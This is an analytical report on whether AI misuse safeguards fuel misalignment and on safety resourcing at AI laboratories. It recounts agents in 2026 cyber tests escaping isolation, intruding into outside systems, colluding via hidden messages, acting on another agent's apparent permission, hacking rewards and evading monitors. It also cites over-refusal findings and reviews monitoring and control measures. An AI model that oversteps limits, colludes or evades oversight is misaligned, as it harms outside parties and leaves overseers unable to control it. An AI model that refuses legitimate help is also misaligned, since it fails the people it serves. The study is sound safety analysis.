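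Campos gives few details of the incident in this post, and a single incident could not establish the cause. The agents might have behaved this way because of their safeguards, or because of an unclear instruction, a message from another agent or a fault in the surrounding software. To test whether the safeguards were responsible, somebody would have to repeat the task many times with versions of the model that differ only in their safeguards.

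Campos proposes three experiments. In one, researchers would write prompts on subjects ranging from close to hacking to clearly unrelated, and measure how often a model acts against its user or seeks power. Campos predicts a steep rise near hacking. Outside researchers could run this test without a developer's help, but a steep rise would not be enough to show that the safeguards caused it. A model working on a cyberattack has more opportunities to do damage than one editing a recipe, whatever its training.

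Campos also proposes that OpenAI and Anthropic review their private data and estimate what share of recent serious cyber incidents involved their models. Each company could double its own figure to roughly estimate the share that closed models enable. If that share were above 50%, Campos would remove the cyber safeguards built into the models, because attackers would evidently be getting around them.

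This test leaves out the attacks that safeguards prevent. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious attacks, 60 of them with closed models, while the safeguards stop another 300. The closed-model share is 60%, which passes Campos's threshold, but removing the safeguards could quadruple the number of attacks.

The remaining experiment comes closest to testing his theory. Developers would compare models with reduced cyber safeguards to their public versions, and run each with content filters ranging from none to very strict. This would help separate the effect of training a model to refuse from the effect of an external filter.

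Campos expects filters to do less damage than refusal training. He still suspects, without much confidence, that they may be enough to cause the problem, because a filter can shut down the agent it catches. That seems less likely if a company adds the filter only after training. Such a filter does not change the model's parameters, so it could affect the model's behavior only if the model had learned about such filters beforehand or could see signs of them while working.

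Campos provisionally favors removing most cyber safeguards, including filters that shut agents down, alongside a large effort to help defenders use AI. He accepts that less skilled attackers would benefit, but thinks sophisticated ones already get around the safeguards, and that the misalignment may be more dangerous than the attacks. For biology, he would keep the classifiers and remove only the safeguards trained into the model.

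The biology proposal is more cautious, because classifiers can block requests that the model fails to refuse, as they did in SecureBio's tests. But a developer that dropped refusal training would have one less protection against jailbreaks that got past the classifiers.

### What narrow training can change

Research on emergent misalignment makes part of Campos's theory more plausible. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then gave some harmful answers to unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The effect evidently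 depended on what the examples implied about why the model was writing flawed code, not on the flawed code alone.

In a related experiment reported in August 2026, Anthropic trained an Opus-class Claude model on 80 real training tasks that models could cheat on. In simulated tests, the model then tried to break out of its restricted environment and attack outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several models that Anthropic had released.

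These experiments show that training on one kind of task can change how a model behaves in very different situations, as Campos's theory requires. But the researchers trained their models to deceive or gave them tasks that rewarded cheating, whereas refusal training rewards a model for declining to help with harm. The experiments therefore cannot show whether refusal training would make a model overly cautious, hostile in the way Campos describes, or even better behaved in other situations.

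Anthropic's result is also evidence against a simple trade-off between the two risks. The model it had trained on tasks that allowed cheating was willing to give advice on making biological weapons when a grader rewarded such advice. Misalignment had made misuse easier, because a model that will do anything for a high score cannot be relied on to refuse dangerous requests. Fixing the training tasks would have reduced both risks.

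Some evidence suggests that refusals spread beyond dangerous requests. MINT Research's *Evaluations of Model Judgment and Safety* (2026) describes "Blind Refusal", in which Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali, Seth Lazar and colleagues used 1,290 invented cases to test whether 18 model configurations would help people get around rules that had lost their legitimacy. The models refused in 75.4% of 19,430 responses. In more than half of those refusals, the model engaged with the reason the rule lacked authority but still would not help.

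Those figures don't show that misuse safeguards caused the refusals, because models might learn respect for rules from many parts of their training. An unhelpful answer is also much less serious than an attempt to gain power, which is what Campos fears. A direct test would compare two copies of one model, one with refusal training and one without, on tasks unrelated to misuse.

### Racing to stay ahead of a rival

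The racing argument is that fear of misuse can lead people to race to build AGI. Suppose the head of an AI company believes that whoever builds AGI first will gain enormous power, and that her company is the most responsible competitor. If misuse is her main concern, she has a reason to build it before anyone less scrupulous does. A government that fears a hostile state can reason the same way.

If the head of an AI lab worries mainly about misalignment and thinks it will be hard to solve, hurrying is among the worst choices she can make. Her good intentions would not help if her own company lost control of its system, and hurrying leaves her researchers less time to work on alignment.

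The argument depends on her belief that her company is the most responsible, but the leaders of several companies can believe this about their own. Even with good motives, each may speed up because they distrust the others. They would then all have less time, and perhaps none would gain a lead.

The argument that fear of misuse pushes companies to race also applies only to fear of what rivals would do with their own AGI. Fear that a terrorist will become a customer gives a company no reason to build faster, and it may give the company a reason to delay a release until its safeguards work. The safeguards that Google DeepMind describes therefore do not push companies to race.

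Fear of a rival does not have to lead to a race. A government could try to slow the rival down, for instance by limiting chip sales, as Amodei favours, and companies could secure their model weights before a pause, as Christiano wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think competition encourages reckless development and raises risks of every kind, so reducing it should lower the risks of both misuse and misalignment. A single company has fewer options because it may be able to slow only itself.

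Fear of a dangerous rival may lead companies to develop AI faster, so concern about misuse could make misalignment worse. It is hard to measure how much of the present speed is due to this fear, because companies also hurry to win customers and investors, and a chief executive who talks about beating a dangerous rival may have both motives.

### The cyber tests of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in which they were supposed to attack only practice systems. The testers wanted to know how much damage the models could do in an attack, so they used versions with weaker safeguards than the public ones.

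| Test | Models involved | How the models reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests, July | Mainly an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved | They got around the controls that isolated them from the internet |
| Tests of Claude by the security company Irregular | Four Claude models | A mistake in the setup left the internet open |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | OpenAI models | A mistake in the setup left the internet open |
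| UK AI Security Institute's tests, July | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | The institute allowed internet access on purpose |

The most serious case in OpenAI's own tests affected Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for each other. They shared discoveries, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained some private data. They also took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests.

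OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four kinds of misalignment: cheating by looking for solutions online, persisting when tasks seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting each other's goals. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents continued intruding after they had the right answer because they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had found it.

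Some agents objected and stopped. In its written reasoning, one called breaking into the company's systems "clearly unethical." Another hesitated, then went ahead when a different agent posted what looked like permission.

OpenAI also admits its own failures. A team had noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a security incident in July did not understand the messages' significance. OpenAI had not run its monitors of models' reasoning on these tests, and now believes they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company learned of the breach a week after it happened. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident independently, but limited their review to events between 7 and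 13 July.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another of similar or greater severity. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because the two shared a name.

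Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents between July and September. At first it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was a simulation. After further study, it concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued its task despite possible harm. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

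The cases at the AI Security Institute were smaller. OpenAI (2026) says two of the 19 events the institute identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used outside accounts and services without permission. The institute had told the models which practice networks to attack but had not specified what they could do on the open internet.

### A trade-off or poor isolation?

Poor isolation explains part of what happened. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post on the security company Sophos's website, Ross McKerchar treats OpenAI's case as mainly a failure of containment and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

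But isolation does not explain why the models behaved as they did. OpenAI had tested its restricted environment, and the agents escaped by finding flaws nobody knew about. The AI Security Institute's models did not need to escape. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Such a large difference in the same test suggests that training matters as well as isolation.

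The incidents give little support to the idea that safeguards cause misalignment. Campos thinks it is significant that so many of them involved cyber tests, but these tests differ from ordinary work in other ways. Anthropic points out that they reward persistence and getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. The testers had also weakened the safeguards. That doesn't rule out Campos's theory, because a model with fewer refusals may still carry effects from earlier safety training. But comparing the same model with and without that training would provide much better evidence than any of these incidents.

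Misuse safeguards might have limited the damage. Anthropic tested the classifiers it uses to stop customers from hacking with Claude Fable 5 and found that they would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. OpenAI was not testing refusal training, and changing a model's instructions and software does not remove its underlying tendencies. Still, a safeguard meant for hostile customers can stop a misaligned agent, which is the overlap Ngo expected.

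The clearest trade-off in these cases is between realistic tests and safe ones. To learn what a model could do for an attacker, testers have to switch off protections and encourage it to attack. OpenAI explains that the AI Security Institute left the internet open so that the agents could find tools, as a real attacker would. Open internet access should make the test a better measure of misuse risk, but it also gives a misaligned model more ways to cause harm during the test.

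Better procedures can reduce this conflict. Anthropic now asks outside testers to isolate their systems by default, confirm that every task has a solution, and monitor models while they work. Testers should also tell a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access, since a false statement may lead the model to doubt whether anything it sees is real. But Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models while it introduced these measures, so for a while it learned less about how people might misuse those models.

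## Whether misuse work took resources from misalignment

A laboratory's researchers, chips and executive time are limited, so work on misuse could have left less of them for misalignment, even if safeguards never made a model behave worse. Laboratories seldom publish budgets that separate the two, so the evidence comes from counts of papers, accounts by former employees, descriptions of teams, and documents that companies and outside testers published in 2026.

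### Three things "took" could mean

Misuse work may have taken people and chips away from misalignment work. Companies may instead have added it while keeping their existing misalignment work. Or it may have brought in people, money and tools that later served both purposes.

Suppose a laboratory starts with 25 safety researchers, 20 of them on misalignment. All the numbers here are invented.

| | At the start | Replacement | Addition | Shared use |
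|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on misalignment | 20 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Researchers on misuse | 5 | 15 | 60 | 60, of whom 25 build tools that also work on misaligned models |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Share on misalignment | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The share of people working on misalignment falls by half in all three cases. The number of people working on it also halves under replacement, but it doubles under addition, from 20 out of 25 to 40 out of 100. Page counts in the research agendas and the list of threats in each safety framework both measure share, so they cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

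Headcounts can mislead too, because they don't show how many people would have worked on misalignment without the misuse work. If the laboratory would have grown to 100 researchers anyway and kept 80% of them on misalignment, it would now have 80 people on misalignment instead of 40. In that case, misuse work took 40 researchers from misalignment even though the team doubled. But if the laboratory hired the extra people only because governments and customers wanted safeguards against misuse, then misuse work took no researchers from misalignment.

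Each account predicts something different. If misuse work replaced misalignment work, alignment teams should have shrunk, or had requests for resources refused, while misuse teams grew. If companies added misuse work alongside it, both kinds of team should have grown, and many of the new staff should have had skills that alignment research doesn't need. If the resources came to serve both, companies should have started using misuse tools and staff to monitor their own models.

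The answer may also depend on the resource. An expert on nerve agents would probably not otherwise have worked on interpretability, but a machine learning researcher might have, and the chips used for misuse experiments could have run misalignment experiments instead.

### What the laboratories published up to 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper into the category that fitted it best. They did not sort the categories into misuse and misalignment, so the last column below is only a rough guide.

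| Category | Papers | Mainly relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Misalignment |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Misalignment |
| Robustness | 10 | Both |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Both |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Misalignment |
| Honest AI | 3 | Misalignment |
| Safety by design | 2 | Misalignment |
| Unlearning | 2 | Misuse |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Misalignment |
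| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Misalignment |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Both |

On this sorting, 59 of the 80 papers (74%) were mainly about misalignment. Even if every paper on robustness and safety evaluations was about misuse, misuse would account for only 21 papers (26%). So misuse had not displaced misalignment in the laboratories' published research by mid-2024.

The count probably misses more work on misuse than on misalignment, which weakens that result. Delaney and colleagues note that companies can safely publish most interpretability research, but that publishing some research on resisting attacks would help attackers. They also left out several kinds of work that are mostly about misuse, such as making models harder to steal and using AI to defend against cyberattacks. The largest category, human feedback, includes the methods developers use to train models to refuse harmful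 requests.

Counting papers is also a poor way to measure effort, because one paper may take a single researcher a month and another may take a large team and thousands of chips.

More importantly, the count gives a single total for two and a half years, so it cannot show whether people moved from one problem to the other during that time. It also ends six months before Anthropic published the first results for its Constitutional Classifiers and nine months before Google DeepMind published its agenda. It is useful mainly as a baseline from before the laboratories' largest known investments in misuse safeguards.

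The baseline sample contained no papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, although Shah and colleagues later treated such control as one of their two lines of defence. Misalignment research had large gaps when misuse research was still small, so something other than misuse research must have caused those gaps.

### The end of Superalignment

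The best-documented case of an alignment team short of resources is OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Both leaders resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would merge the team into its broader research.

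For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the Superalignment team's work, and all of them said the team never received anything close to 20%. Its share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, was much smaller. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

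OpenAI's pledge was ambiguous. If the company had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, the pledge could mean 20 units spread evenly over four years, which is 5 units a year. If its annual computing later grew to 300 units, the team's 5 units would be less than 2% of it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether to expect equal yearly amounts or a small allocation at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the second schedule, OpenAI would not technically have broken its promise after ten months.

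The refused requests are better evidence than the missing 20%, because they show what happened when the team asked for something specific. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of the sources supported his account. They said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days, but another source said the problem had existed from the start.

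### Did Preparedness gain what Superalignment lost?

OpenAI was building up a different safety team in the same months. In its first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, it promised a dedicated team to test the limits of its models' capabilities and report on the results. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the passage. The framework covered cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and models that act autonomously, so most of these tests concerned misuse.

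The timing fits replacement, but little else supports it. The passage describes what the Preparedness team would do and gives no number of staff or chips. Testing an existing model also generally needs much less computing than the training experiments an alignment team might want to run. Kahn names the executives who took part in refusing the Superalignment team's requests, but quotes nobody who said the chips went to Preparedness or any other misuse work. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

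The reply to Leike from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives some support to the view that misuse work replaced misalignment work. They described putting much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing, and less on theoretical methods for making more powerful future models safe. That would favour a team like Preparedness over one like Superalignment. But testers can look for deception in a current model as well as for knowledge of weapons, so choosing present systems over future ones wasn't quite the same as choosing misuse over misalignment. The choice hurt misalignment work more because much of the worry about misalignment concerned systems that didn't yet exist.

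Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including the cofounder John Schulman. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic to work on alignment, so the field did not lose them. In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded a team outside alignment, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, who was first author on the 2018 report on malicious use, resigned the same month.

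Brundage's departure is weak evidence against the claim that the company was moving resources from misalignment to misuse. He was one of the people most associated with bringing misuse into AI research, but his team did not build safeguards, so his departure does not show much about the size of the teams that did.

### Who the safeguards teams hire

Anthropic's hiring for misuse work seems to draw few people away from alignment, because few of the weapons and crime specialists it wanted for the misuse vacancies that Axios counted would otherwise be doing alignment research. Anthropic could in theory have spent the money on alignment researchers instead, but a company of its size is more likely to run short of suitable researchers than of money to pay them.

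Dave Orr wanted to hire machine learning experts for the same company's Safeguards team. Those experts could have worked on alignment instead, so the two teams do compete, at least for new staff.

Vacancies are still a weak measure. They show where a company wants to grow, but not how many people it already has or whether it fills the jobs. A well-staffed alignment team might advertise fewer jobs than a new safeguards team.

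### The institute that changed its name

Governments may also have redirected resources. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. "Security" suggests protection from criminals and hostile states, so the new name could imply that the institute had moved from misalignment to misuse.

The institute's technical work isn't organised in a way that fits that expectation. Writing under its new name, the AI Security Institute lists three technical teams and says it is hiring for all of them. Safeguards Analysis works on misuse, while Control and Alignment both work on loss of control. Control designs measures that should hold even if an AI system tries to defeat them. The institute also offers academics and non-profit organisations grants of up to £200,000 for research on making AI safer and more secure.

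Two teams out of three is also a share, and the institute might have many more people in Safeguards Analysis than in the other two teams. But the list shows that the institute kept doing alignment research after it changed its name. It also planned to expand. It had spent the previous year mostly building tests of what models can do and what risks they pose, and now meant to do more to reduce those risks. Work on both misuse and misalignment stood to gain from that, as we would expect if misuse work was added to misalignment work rather than taking resources from it.

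The institute justifies keeping the teams separate by saying that safeguards against misuse are "not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs", which counts against the idea of shared use. A classifier that catches customers asking about nerve agents has never been up against a model that uses knowledge of how the classifier works to try to evade it. Some of the tools may carry over, but somebody still has to test them against such a model, and the institute has a separate team for that. The institute also thinks that control methods will stop working reliably once AI systems become capable enough, so money spent on monitors would not remove the need for alignment research.

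By October 2026 the institute's concerns had moved further towards what happens inside the laboratories. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Hostile customers can't reach a model at that stage, though thieves and insiders might. The model's own misbehaviour could also cause harm then, as OpenAI's tests had shown in July.

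### Four companies open their internal models

The clearest sign that misuse had not pushed misalignment aside by 2026 is a METR project that dealt only with misalignment. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control, and it described the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

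Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the companies on what it could disclose, and then wrote a public report.

METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions an agent is capable of), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether it could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious attempts to shut it down. It expected that to change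 substantially within months.

This all happened before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, so the companies were not simply reacting to those incidents. They spent staff time on the project and revealed information they normally keep secret. In a separate project, one Anthropic employee had also arranged for a red team to work inside the company, and METR used the findings.

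In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development, but it also describes the limits. A company could withdraw without outsiders knowing at any point before it approved the release of its information. Companies could also remove details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. But it did not need their approval for the public report, which some earlier agreements had required.

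These limits affect how much the assessment reveals about the companies' safety, but they matter less for the question of resources. Four leading developers agreed to take part in an exercise about misaligned agents, and a second round is tentatively planned for late 2026. The project can't show how much they spent. Having a few employees answer METR's questions would cost a laboratory almost nothing compared with a large training run. METR's finding also suggests that the companies' existing controls were not yet strong enough.

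### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's response to its July incident took far more resources. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest model it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Misuse was part of the reason, because the company feared that its next model would reach the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. But the new controls on its research systems were meant to contain the models themselves.

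On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Earlier safety cases, such as those described in Clymer et al. and Goemans et al., were mainly about releasing a model to the public. OpenAI wanted structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. It admitted that nobody could yet make them as rigorous as the safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants, and called that standard an aspiration.

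The guidelines cover three technical subjects, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The team has to look for flaws in the training tasks that would let a model earn rewards by cheating, secure the restricted environment that the model works in, and monitor the model. Training stops automatically if an important alert isn't answered by a deadline.

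Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a "dissent report", and the training team has to reply. A group of senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, reviews the result, and any one of them can stop the run. The leaders responsible for a run are also judged on its safety in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them.

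None of the three technical subjects is about deliberate misuse by customers. Even if misuse work had taken resources from misalignment in earlier years, OpenAI was now asking its most senior researchers to spend time on misalignment, and had given them the power to halt its most valuable projects because of it. The guidelines are OpenAI's own account of its intentions, though, and the veto matters only if the researchers are prepared to use it.

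OpenAI stopped work again that autumn. On 20 September an agent in training found a fault in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. By not training its best models for eleven days, OpenAI gave up more computing than Superalignment's members said they had ever obtained.

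### One set of protections for both risks

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, gives the best evidence that the same protections serve against both misuse and misalignment. It describes four kinds: aligning the model, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring what happens so that people can step in. The company relies on different ones as a model moves from research to public release.

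| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI does not rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it keeps models off the internet and monitors everything they write. It can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Isolation becomes much less useful once employees use a model for real work, because they give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. Before employees start using a model this way, OpenAI tests its alignment and adds the classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for public releases.

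日本時事新聞 reports that after a model's release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to investigate suspicious activity across accounts. They look for people seeking help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, people trying to copy the model, and misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI therefore uses one system to investigate both misuse and misalignment. Reviewers who learned to track a hostile customer across several accounts can use some of the same skills to track a model that is doing something nobody asked for.

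The document doesn't establish which problem brought in the resources for each protection. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of its own agents because of a misaligned model, so concern about misalignment may now bring in resources for misuse work as much as the other way round. Shared tools can also hide a shortage of work on misalignment. If a team investigates fraud, weapons and misaligned agents, and most alerts are about fraud, it could spend nearly all its time on customers while the company counts it as working on both misuse and misalignment.

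The risk processes in OpenAI's governance framework from earlier in the year apply to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

### Competition with products

Commercial pressure and weak support from executives may explain the shortages in alignment research better than misuse work does, since both could occur without anyone preferring misuse work. Superalignment's members lost decisions about computing power to managers responsible for all of OpenAI's research, and Leike blamed the priority given to products. According to Kahn's sources, when Sutskever stopped taking part, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for chips.

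More recent accounts are similar. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that months before OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, two employees emailed executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Better monitoring of those tests would have helped against misaligned agents, and executives refused it to meet a release date.

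David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned soon afterwards. In The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames a culture of sprinting from one launch to the next, which he says leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's complaint is about safety in general, and such haste would also weaken safeguards against misuse.

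These sources are biased, because people who resign or talk to reporters have usually lost an argument. They also all concern OpenAI. Still, these people had little reason to protect the misuse teams, and someone whose project had lost its chips to a biosecurity team could have said so.

The pattern of research also supports the commercial explanation. Delaney and colleagues looked at how far each kind of safety research improves a company's reputation, helps it comply with regulation or makes its products more useful. Training on human feedback does all three to some extent, and it had the most papers. They expected little growth in companies' incentives to study models deliberately made misaligned, interactions between many AI systems, or new designs that are safe from the start. These areas had three papers in total. If misuse work had taken resources from misalignment research, it is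 hard to see why it would not also have taken them from the part that makes chatbots more helpful.

Their forecast has not held up completely. Anthropic has since built several misaligned models for study, including the one trained on tasks that it could cheat on. Either the incentives changed when misalignment became visible in real products, or some companies will pay for research that does little for their sales. By August 2026 Altman was saying that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Saying that about his own models gives him a commercial reason to fix them.

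Commercial pressure and replacement can also work together. A company will fund whatever it needs to release its next model. Customers, regulators and the company's own framework may require a classifier against biological weapons by the launch date, while nobody requires a method for supervising superintelligence. The safeguards team then grows and the alignment team doesn't, which to the alignment team looks just like losing resources to misuse.

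A company that dropped its misuse classifier would probably spend the savings on releasing the model sooner. Alignment researchers would get the money only if someone with authority over the budget had already decided to give it to them. OpenAI had publicly promised its Superalignment team computing power, but in 2023 and 2024 the team could not get it.
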